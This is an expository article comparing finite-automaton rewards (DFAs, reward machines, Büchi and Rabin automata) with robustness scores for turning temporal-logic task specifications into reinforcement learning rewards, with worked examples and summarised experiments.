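# Temporal logic as a reward for a single reinforcement learning agent: finite automata and robustness scores compared

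## Rewards for tasks that unfold over time

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A person has to write the function that produces the reward, and for many tasks this is hard to get right. One way to write it is with temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, such as "visit A, then C, and never enter D". Engineers have long used temporal logic to specify what software and hardware should do, and since the 1990s researchers have also used it to specify what an agent should earn reward for.

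A learning algorithm needs numerical rewards, and there are two main ways to get them from a formula. One is to compile the formula into a finite automaton, a state machine that tracks progress on the task, and reward the agent when the automaton changes state. The other is to score a whole run by the margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and the action. In the standard model the reward is Markovian, which means that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory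 is the sequence of states the agent passes through in an episode.

The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the first step counts in full, and the same reward on the fifth step counts as 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Chance usually affects both the environment and the policy, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return. For tasks of fixed length some researchers drop the discount, as Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains: a finite sum cannot grow without limit, and discounting tilts the agent towards short-term rewards.

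Standard learning algorithms rely on a Markovian reward. For each pair of a state and an action, Q-learning, for example, keeps one estimate of the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. This works only if a single number per pair is enough to represent the expected return.

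### Why the current state is not enough

A robot moves along a line, and its state is its position x. It starts at x = 5 and has to reach region A, where x < 2, and then region C, where x > 8. A reward of 1 for each arrival in A or C would not capture this task, because the robot would get the same total by visiting C before A or by visiting A twice.

Choosing different reward values does not help. Suppose the robot moves two units at a time and has eight steps, enough for two round trips from x = 5. A low trip is 5, 3, 1, 3, 5 and a high trip is 5, 7, 9, 7, 5. Let v be the discounted reward of a low trip and w that of a high trip. The second trip begins four steps later, so its reward is multiplied by γ⁴, and going low and then high earns v + γ⁴w. For this to beat going low twice, which earns v + γ⁴v, w must be larger than v. For it to beat going high twice, which earns w + γ⁴w, v must be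 larger than w. These conditions contradict each other, so no Markovian reward on positions and moves makes "first A, then C" the single best plan.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved more broadly that for each of three ways of defining a task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories), there are environments and tasks that no Markovian reward can capture. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also sampled sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 at a time, in environments with a handful of states and actions. Nearly every setting produced some sets that no Markovian reward could capture. The policies in this work have no memory, so these failures are separate from those that arise when the task itself depends on the past.

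A reward that depends on history is non-Markovian. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes how an agent that treats this reward as Markovian may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, whether or not anyone has asked. Which one it learns depends on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make.

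If the reward and the policy depend on the entire history, nobody can list a reward for each history, because there are infinitely many. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so fast with their length. The usual remedy is to add to the state only the part of the past that matters. For the coffee task, one yes/no variable that records whether a request is outstanding is enough. Gaon and Brafman write that such an addition is always possible except in pathological cases. But finding a good one by hand takes considerable skill, especially if the enlarged state space has to stay small. Bacchus and colleagues therefore had the designer write the rewarded behaviour as a temporal formula, and gave an algorithm that works out from it what to add to the state.

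### Formulas about the order of events

The smallest parts of a formula are atomic propositions, yes/no statements about the current state such as "in region A". A labelling function connects them to the environment. It takes a state, or in some versions a transition, and returns the set of propositions that are true there. The familiar connectives "and", "or" and "not" combine propositions at a single moment, and temporal operators relate one moment to others:

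- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later moment.
- G φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later moment.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.
- X φ, "next φ": φ holds at the next moment.

Nesting temporal operators specifies the order of visits. "F a and F c" requires the robot to visit both regions in either order, while "F(a and F c)" requires it to visit A and later visit C. To also keep the robot out of C until it reaches A, a designer can add "(not c) U a".

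Four logics built on these operators recur in work on rewards. They differ in the basic statements they allow, in the length of the traces on which they evaluate a formula, and in their treatment of time limits. (A trace is the record of what holds at each moment of a run.)

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses atomic propositions to describe infinite traces, so it suits tasks without an end. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of a conference room whenever it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. The first requirement has the form "G F office", which means that at every moment the robot will visit the office again.

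LTLf uses the syntax of LTL but interprets formulas over finite traces, which changes what some of them mean. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that "G F φ" and "F G φ" are both equivalent to "φ holds at the last moment" on a finite trace. A patrol formula from LTL therefore becomes a requirement about where the robot stops. Conditional formulas are less affected. For example, "always, if there is a request, then eventually a delivery" is still a useful requirement on a finite run.

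*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements include predicates, which are inequalities on real-valued functions of the state, such as "distance to the goal is below 0.2". Its temporal operators carry time intervals, so an engineer can require, for instance, that a signal drop below 1 within 600 time units after a trigger and stay there for at least 300.

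Truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) also uses predicates, but it evaluates them on finite trajectories of any length and makes time bounds optional. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) designed it for robots because they found STL's time bounds inconvenient. They argued that to teach a robot to put a beer in the fridge, a designer using STL would have to set time limits for opening the door, placing the bottle and closing the door, and that if a limit were too tight for the hardware, there could be no policy that satisfies the formula. This objection applies to the 2004 version of STL, which is based on a bounded subset of an older real-time logic. It applies less to a later definition by Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, which allows finite signals and intervals with no upper bound.

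| Logic | Basic statements | Traces | Time bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Atomic propositions | Infinite | None |
| LTLf | Atomic propositions | Finite | None |
| STL | Predicates on real-valued signals, and Boolean variables | Finite or infinite signals in continuous time | An interval on each operator, unbounded in some versions |
| TLTL | Predicates on states | Finite | Optional |

Propositions and predicates differ partly in where the arithmetic is done. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that must come within a certain distance of a box, check that the box has the right ID, and check that it weighs less than 10. In LTLf, all of this is one true-or-false proposition, and a programmer has to write separate code to compute the distance and look up the ID and weight. With predicates, the formula itself contains the inequalities, so a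 reader can see them and an algorithm can measure how far each is from being true.

### The robot on a line

The robot from above, with one safety rule added, serves as the example from here on. It starts at x = 5, must reach x below 2, must later reach x above 8, and must always keep x below 10. Let a stand for x < 2, c for x > 8 and s for x < 10. The formula is

F(a and F c) and G s.

If a, c and s are atomic propositions that a labelling function supplies, this is a formula of LTLf. If they are the inequalities themselves, it is a formula of TLTL. Three trajectories of six positions each show the cases that matter:

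| Trajectory | Positions | Where a holds | Where c holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9 | at 1 | at 9 | Satisfies the formula |
| T2 | 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 7.5 | at 1 | nowhere | Violates it, stopping half a unit short of c |
| T3 | 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3 | nowhere | at 9 | Violates it, taking the regions in the wrong order |

All three keep x below 10. T3 reaches the high region first, turns back, and runs out of steps at x = 3, before reaching the low region. One more step would take it to x = 1, but it would then have to return to the high region.

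T1 satisfies c only in its final state, so the result depends on whether "eventually" covers that state. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition for LTLf includes it. The time range that Li and colleagues give for TLTL, read literally, excludes the final state, but their worked example includes it. If we follow the example, T1 satisfies the formula in both logics.

The move from 7 to 9 is the last step of T1, where it completes the task, and the second step of T3, where it achieves nothing. A Markovian reward must be the same for both. T2 has the same labels as the run 5, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3, which reaches the low region and then hardly moves. The labelling function reduces positions to yes/no statements, so the labels don't show that T2 was a near miss.

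### Two ways to turn the formula into a reward

The first answer is an automaton that records progress. Software translates the formula into a finite set of automaton states, with conditions on the labels that determine when the automaton moves between them. For the robot, the automaton has to distinguish "has not yet been to A" from "has been to A and still needs C". The agent then learns on pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, and the MDP on these pairs is called the product MDP. At x = 7, the agent can now keep separate estimates for before and after the visit to A. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a reward can be non-Markovian in the environment's states and still be Markovian in the pairs. According to *About Time* (2025), most approaches that start from LTL translate the formula into a machine of this kind.

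The second answer is a score that measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. Each predicate has a distance. At x = 7.5, for example, the robot misses "x above 8" by 0.5. Fixed rules for the connectives and temporal operators combine these distances into one number for the whole trajectory, called its robustness. Robustness is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. T2 and T3 both fail, but T2 gets the higher score because it fails by less. Li and colleagues used robustness directly as the reward, in place of one that an expert writes and tunes by hand.

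### Four questions for comparing them

An automaton's state records progress through the task, and the agent can use this memory when choosing actions. A robustness score is computed from the whole trajectory, but it does not by itself give the agent any record of progress during the episode. Li and colleagues trained policies with separate parameters for each time step, so that the robot could at least behave differently early and late in a run.

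The two approaches can also be compared by how often the learner gets a signal. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to define the task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Formulas define tasks well, but Olivieri and colleagues observe that goals in logical form tend to give sparse rewards, which are zero at most steps and notoriously hard to learn from. A plain automaton reward for the robot might be nonzero only on completion, so T2 and T3 would both receive zero. Robustness gives them different scores, but in its basic form it "can only be evaluated as a terminal reward", as Li and colleagues put it, so the learner must work out which earlier moves deserve credit. Either approach needs further work to produce dense rewards, which carry information at most steps.

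The policy that earns the most reward may not be the one the designer wanted. Li and colleagues repeat a well-known example in which a robot rewarded only for cleaning up a mess may learn to make one first. A formula states the goal more exactly, but the agent still maximises expected return. The designer usually wants a high satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a trajectory produced by the policy satisfies the formula. Whether the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability depends on how the designer converts the formula into a reward.

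Finally, the rewards differ in what a person can read from them. A formula is short, and its operators correspond to ordinary words. But a reader who sees only the symbol *a* has to trust the code behind it, and Olivieri and colleagues argue that treating the labelling function as a black box undermines the interpretability for which people chose logic. Predicates show the thresholds. However, the reward then becomes a single number computed from many margins, and a person cannot tell from a low score alone whether the robot went to the wrong place, went in the wrong order or came too close to a limit.

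## Automaton rewards for tasks that finish

The robot on the line finishes its task once it has been to A and then to C, so a finite trace is enough to decide whether it succeeded. A designer can write such a task in LTLf. Software then translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), and the agent receives a reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state.

### From the formula to the automaton

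A DFA has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states and a transition function. It reads a trace one label at a time, where a label is the set of propositions that hold at that moment. The transition function gives exactly one next state for each state and label. The DFA accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state after the last label. For every LTLf formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

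One way to build the DFA is formula progression, which *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses. A program reads one label and rewrites the formula as what the rest of the trace has to satisfy. A proposition becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" otherwise. "F φ" becomes "φ′ or F φ", where φ′ is what remains of φ after the label, because φ can come true now or later. "G φ" becomes "φ′ and G φ". Each distinct formula becomes an automaton state.

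The robot's formula is F(a and F c) and G s. At x = 5 only s holds, and rewriting gives the same formula back. At x = 1 both a and s hold, and the result is "(F c or F(a and F c)) and G s". The second alternative cannot be true unless F c is true as well, so this shortens to "F c and G s". A later visit to x = 9 leaves only "G s". If the robot ever reaches x = 10, s fails and the formula becomes false for good. That makes four states:

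| Automaton state | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Next state if s holds | Next state if s fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | F(a and F c) and G s | A seen if a holds, otherwise start | Trap |
| A seen | F c and G s | Accepted if c holds, otherwise A seen | Trap |
| Accepted | G s | Accepted | Trap |
| Trap | False | Trap | Trap |

The condition on each transition is called its guard. For example, the guard from "A seen" to "accepted" is "c and s". The table omits the transition from start directly to accepted, which would occur on a label with both a and c. The robot never produces that label because no position is both below 2 and above 8.

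A state is accepting if its remaining formula is true when the trace stops there. After the trace stops, "F c" can no longer come true and nothing can break "G s", so "accepted" is the only accepting state. The robot can still leave this state by overshooting to x = 10. A designer can prevent this by ending the episode at the first acceptance, when the trace so far satisfies the formula. If the robot must respect the limit for some fixed time afterwards, the designer has to delay the reward until that time is up.

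Progression can produce very long formulas, but *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) proved that the smallest DFA for a rewritten formula is no larger than the DFA for the original. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) instead translates the formula into first-order logic and passes the result to MONA, a tool that builds automata from logical formulas. Zhu, Pu and Vardi (2019), in *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation*, tried two second-order encodings with simpler quantifiers and found that the first-order encoding still performed better.

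The main drawback is the automaton's size, since the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) showed that translation takes exponentially less computation when the formula describes the past instead of the future. The robot's task would then read "c held at some moment, a held then or earlier, and s has held throughout". But the designer has to write the formula this way from the start, because converting between the two forms takes a lot of computation. The tools in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) save work by creating automaton states only when a search reaches them.

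### Running the three trajectories

The simplest reward pays 1 when the automaton enters "accepted" and 0 at every other step. On the three trajectories it gives:

| Trajectory | Positions | Automaton state after each position | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9 | start, start, A seen, A seen, A seen, accepted | 1 |
| T2 | 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 7.5 | start, start, A seen, A seen, A seen, A seen | 0 |
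| T3 | 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3 | start, start, start, start, start, start | 0 |

T2 completes half the task and T3 completes none of it. The automaton ends in "A seen" on T2 and in "start" on T3, but both earn zero reward.

### The product MDP and the reward machine

The agent learns on the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the environment's probability p(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the automaton's next state for q and the new label, and with probability zero otherwise.

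A designer may have several formulas, each with its own reward. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) builds one automaton per formula and adds each to the state. If the product is as small as possible before an automaton is added, it is still as small as possible afterwards.

A reward machine generalises the DFA with its single payment. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and later simplified the definition. For an environment with states S and actions A, and a set P of propositions, a reward machine consists of

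- a finite set U of machine states, with an initial state u₀ in U;
- a finite set F of terminal states, none of which is in U;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a state in U and a label and returns the next state, in U or F;
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes a state in U and returns an ordinary reward function on (s, a, s′).

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes a machine state and a label and returns a number. The robot's automaton becomes a simple reward machine with U = {start, A seen} and F = {accepted, trap}. Its reward is 1 for a label that takes the machine into "accepted", and 0 otherwise. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) builds this pattern into its definition, with one accepting and one rejecting state. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the labelling function labels moves, not positions, so the machine gets its first label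 after the first move. This makes no difference when the robot starts at x = 5, but a robot that started inside A would get no credit for its starting position.

The reward is Markovian on the pair (s, u) because earlier history matters only through the machine state u. The step (s, a, s′) determines the label, the label and u determine the next machine state, and δᵣ(u) gives the reward. For the robot, the move from 7 to 9 gives a reward of 1 from (7, A seen) and 0 from (7, start). Any policy on the pairs has the same expected return in the product MDP as in the original problem, so a learning algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs also finds them here.

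Without discounting, a reward of 1 on acceptance makes the expected return equal to the probability of acceptance. Discounting also rewards speed, so the policy that maximises this return may not maximise the probability of satisfaction. Suppose a slow route always succeeds on the twentieth step, while a fast one succeeds on the fifth step half the time and otherwise ends in the trap. With γ = 0.9, the slow route has an expected return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, and the fast one 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. The agent will therefore prefer the fast route, even though it fails half the time. A discount factor close enough to 1 reverses the preference, but it also makes the agent plan over a longer horizon.

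Designers can also start from formal languages other than LTLf. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) proposed reward machines in *LTL and Beyond* as a common format into which software translates many formal languages, so that a learning method written for reward machines works for all of them. Three such methods deal with sparse rewards.

### Shaping with a potential

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the learner. Done carelessly, it changes which policy is best: a robot that earned a bonus for every arrival in A might go in and out of A forever. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and replaces the reward r(s, a, s′) with

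r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If terminal states have potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No policy can change this term, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that optimal policies stay optimal, and that any other form of added reward can change which policies are optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that terminal states must have potential zero for this guarantee to hold.

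With an automaton, the potential can depend on the automaton state alone. If "A seen" has a potential of 1, the other three states have 0, and γ = 0.9, then shaping adds 0.9 for entering "A seen", −0.1 for each further step there, and −1 for leaving it. T2 therefore receives 0.9 on its second step, which gives the learner immediate feedback that reaching A was useful. It then receives −0.1 on each of the next two steps and −1 when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero, so its discounted total is exactly 0. T3 also totals 0, and T1 totals 0.9⁴, just as without shaping. Shaping thus gives earlier feedback on progress, but by the theorem it cannot make a half-finished run worth more than a run that achieved nothing.

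Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at each state's value, and a poor guess can slow learning.

Camacho and colleagues compute the guess automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent chooses the next label freely, and calculate the best return from each machine state. For the robot, with γ = 0.9, this gives 1 for "A seen" and 0.9 for "start". The potential is the negative of these values, so the robot earns 0.09 for each step in "start" and 0.1 for each step in "A seen". The calculation has to exclude the impossible label with both a and c, because otherwise "start" also gets 1 and the two states have the same potential.

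Toro Icarte and colleagues point out an odd side effect of this choice in an example with the same structure. Because all terminal states need the same potential, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for reaching any of them, including the trap. The guarantee still holds, because an agent that stayed in "start" forever would collect the same 0.9 in small amounts over time. But early in training, before the agent has seen those amounts add up, the trap can look attractive.

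*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee applies to this kind of potential, not to reward machines in general. The guarantee also does not cover how well an agent performs with limited training. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, tested a potential based on shortest paths in the automaton. On one gridworld, learning became slightly less stable and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the agent fell back on the safest policy, which earned no reward.

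### Replaying each step for every machine state

The environment's transitions don't depend on the machine state, and the agent knows the machine, so after any step it can work out what would have happened from every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience. After a move from s to s′, the algorithm computes the reward and next machine state for every state in U, then updates its estimates as if each of these steps had happened.

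On T3, the robot moves from 7 to 9 while the machine is in "start", and earns nothing. The replay for "A seen" gives the same move a reward of 1, because it would have completed the task from that state. T2 contains the moves from 5 to 3, 1, 4 and then 7. Together, the two failed runs contain every move of T1, so with repeated updates a Q-learner can learn that T1 succeeds before it has completed the task itself.

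Tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each pair and action, still converges to an optimal policy with this method, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. The invented steps do not prevent this convergence because they follow the environment's true probabilities. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, and it multiplies the number of updates by the number of machine states.

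### One sub-policy per transition

The machine's transitions also divide the task into parts. Toro Icarte and colleagues train one sub-policy for each transition. Each sub-policy gets a bonus for causing its own transition and, optionally, a penalty for causing a different one. A higher-level policy chooses which sub-policy to run next. The robot needs only two, one for reaching A and one for going from A to C, and the designer can leave out the sub-policies that lead to the trap.

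Learning a separate sub-policy for each part of a task is often fast, but it can produce a worse overall policy, because each sub-policy is trained to finish its own part as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. If an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, the coffee sub-policy leads it to the nearest machine, even if a slightly farther one is on the route to the office.

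### Experiments on grids and simulated robots

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with a plain learner on the product MDP. They wrote most of the tasks directly as reward machines, and the labels were always correct.

The first environment was an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without stepping on any decorations. Across 60 runs of tabular Q-learning, the learner that used counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal behaviour on all four tasks and did far better than the plain learner. Sub-policies improved faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. Shaping helped both the plain and counterfactual learners but made the sub-policies worse, which the researchers could not explain. When the agent learned only the hardest task, the gap between the counterfactual and plain learners shrank.

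The researchers tested ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, where the agent gathers materials and makes objects from them. They ran six trials on each of ten random maps. Rewards were much rarer here, and the researchers describe plain Q-learning as hopeless. The other methods ranked in the same order as in the office.

The third environment, water world, is a box of bouncing coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so a neural network replaced the table of estimates. Across ten maps with two trials each, counterfactual experience gave the best policies. When one network had to learn all ten tasks, shaping lowered the performance of every method.

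The last tests ran each method 20 times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps with counterfactual experience and about six with sub-policies. The sub-policies ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the counterfactual learner slowed down in time to turn. The plain learner was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

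The researchers designed the other HalfCheetah task to favour sub-policies. The robot had to pass a series of points and earned a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. With sub-policies, it got there in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experience, it took 120 steps in some runs, but the method was unreliable because only the last machine state gives a reward, and replaying a step for the other states adds little. The best method therefore depends on whether the agent, while working on one part of the task, happens to do things that count towards another.

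The extra updates cost time, especially when one agent learns many tasks and replays each step for all of them:

| Environment | Plain learner | Counterfactual experience | Sub-policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
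| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

For a single task in water world, the running times differed little, at 3.1 hours for the plain learner and 3.4 with counterfactual experience. Simulated steps took little computation in all these environments. On a physical robot, each step takes time and wears the hardware, so a method that needs fewer steps is more useful there than these running times suggest.

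### Predicates and hindsight

The automaton ignores how close T2 came to C, and none of these three methods changes that. The framework of Olivieri and colleagues, which lets a formula contain inequalities and other first-order conditions, recovers some of this information during training. Their program replaces each condition with a letter, translates the resulting LTLf formula into a DFA, and has a general-purpose solver check at each step which conditions hold. To keep this tractable, they removed operators that compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step. The solver's answers are still only true or false, so the reward is as sparse as before. (Some later methods put real-valued margins into the guards themselves.)

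Olivieri and colleagues address sparsity by adding hindsight experience replay to counterfactual experience. Hindsight replay relabels a failed episode as if its endpoint had been the goal. T2 ends at 7.5 in "A seen", so relabelling makes it a successful run to that pair. A neural network that receives the goal as an input can then generalise from reaching 7.5 to reaching 8.5. They relabel both the real episode and its counterfactual copies.

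They tested the combination on four parking tasks and three tasks for a two-jointed arm, with 20 runs per method. Only the combination learned the hardest parking task, in which a car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given spot at the right angle. On the two tasks where the car only had to reach a position at the end, counterfactual experience alone did about as well as the combination. Hindsight replay mattered more when the final goal was hard to find. The results for the arm were less clear. No method consistently had the highest success rate, although the combination learned faster on two of the three tasks.

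### Tracking every part of the formula

A single automaton state can also hide differences in what the agent has done. On T3 the robot visits C too early, and the automaton stays in "start", as it would if the robot never left x = 5. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) label each part of the formula as true, false or still open at each time step. On T3, "F c" was true from the first step, while "F(a and F c)" stayed open until the episode ended. If the robot never moved, "F c" would stay open too.

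Brindise and colleagues suggest using these records for exploration, for example by rewarding the agent only when it produces a record that earlier behaviour did not. Keeping the records requires a much larger memory. For the formula "whenever α holds, β holds at the next step", the DFA has four states, while the five parts of the formula allow up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations at each time step. They proved that the records are logically correct and that the computation grows at most with the square of the trace's length, and exponentially with the depth of the formula. They ran no reinforcement learning experiments, so whether the extra detail helps an agent learn is an open question.

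### Noisy rewards

When the designer doesn't supply a reward machine, the agent has to infer one that explains the rewards it sees, which is difficult when those rewards are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, gives the example of a miner who fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. An ordinary reward machine outputs a fixed number for each transition, so a method that tries to infer one from noisy rewards either finds no machine that fits or keeps adding states to account for the noise.

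A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and uses it to learn a policy. When an observed reward is too far from the predicted average, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the episodes that have contradicted its guesses so far. The method converges to an optimal policy if the agent is given a bound on the noise and the noise is small enough that rewards with different averages can be told apart.

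Corazza and colleagues ran their method and two others ten times each on the mining task and on a farming task. Their method learned the best policy on both tasks, while an earlier inference method for noise-free rewards timed out on both. The third method, which repeats episodes to average out the noise, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same episode rarely occurs twice. Without noise, all three did equally well. These results concern noise in the rewards. Errors in the labels are a separate problem because they can put the machine in the wrong state.

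### Tasks that no reward machine can express

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. It can express the same patterns as regular expressions, which cover sequences, choices and loops but not unlimited counting. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must see the letter A some number of times, then B, and then C exactly as many times as it saw A. For this task, a reward machine would need a new state for every possible count. Bester and colleagues add counters to the machine, and the agent then learns on triples of environment state, machine state and counter values.

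A reward machine can handle some tasks that never end by giving a reward for each lap of a patrol, as in the HalfCheetah task. But Shao notes that it cannot express a condition on an entire infinite sequence, such as visiting two offices infinitely often. No finite part of a run can show whether the agent has met such a condition, so the automaton needs a different rule for success, called Büchi acceptance.

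## Automaton rewards for tasks that never end

A robot that has to keep visiting two offices forever never finishes, so a designer has no moment at which to reward it for success. In LTL the task is "G F o₁ and G F o₂", where o₁ and o₂ hold in the two offices. The robot's behaviour so far never settles whether it satisfies this formula, because it could stop after a thousand rounds or start after standing still for an hour. The reward therefore has to match the automaton's rule for accepting infinite traces.

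### Büchi acceptance

A Büchi automaton has the same parts as a DFA, but it accepts an infinite trace if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues give a three-state example for the two-office task. One state waits for office 1, another waits for office 2, and the accepting state marks a completed round. If the robot stops visiting either office, the automaton eventually stays in a waiting state and never reaches the accepting state again.

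If only the first visit to an accepting state were rewarded, the robot would have no reason to make a second round, so every visit has to be rewarded. But a fixed reward per visit also favors frequent visits, and the Büchi condition does not depend on frequency. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to reach an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second reaches one at every step; otherwise it never reaches one. The first policy is better for the task. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, however, its expected discounted return is about 10.5, while the second policy's is 50. A discount factor closer to 1 does not reverse this ranking, because the average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5.

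### Rewards from Rabin automata

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. Suppose the robot on the line must eventually go below x = 2 and stay there forever, which is written "F G a". When the robot enters the region, the labels so far do not show whether it will stay, so there is no correct time for a deterministic automaton to move to an accepting state.

A Rabin automaton uses a richer condition, made up of one or more pairs (B, G) of sets. It accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. One pair is enough for "F G a", with B covering the moments when a fails and G those when it holds. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, and researchers had already used them to compute policies for environments with known probabilities.

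Sadigh, Kim and colleagues turned them into rewards in 2014 by giving each pair its own reward function on the product MDP, with a penalty for B, a positive reward for G and zero otherwise. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, at least one of these reward functions leads to such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

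Hahn and colleagues disproved this with a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row is labeled g₀, the other cell in its column is labeled g₁, and the opposite corner is labeled b. The robot must eventually stay in g₀ for good or stay in g₁ for good, and it must never enter b. In every cell it can rest or go. "Go" takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The best policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds because the robot lands on either g₀ or g₁.

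The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁, so each reward function pays for resting in only one of the two cells. Take the reward for g₀, with p = 1/2. Half the time, the first move leads to g₀ and the robot rests there. Otherwise it is in g₁, where resting earns no positive reward, so it goes again. That move takes it back to the start half the time and into b half the time. If V is its probability of ending up in g₀, then

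V = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V,

which gives V = 2/3. The reward for g₁ gives the same result by symmetry. Whichever reward the designer chooses, the learner ends up with a policy that fails one time in three, although a policy that never fails exists. For other values of p, the two success probabilities are 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p).

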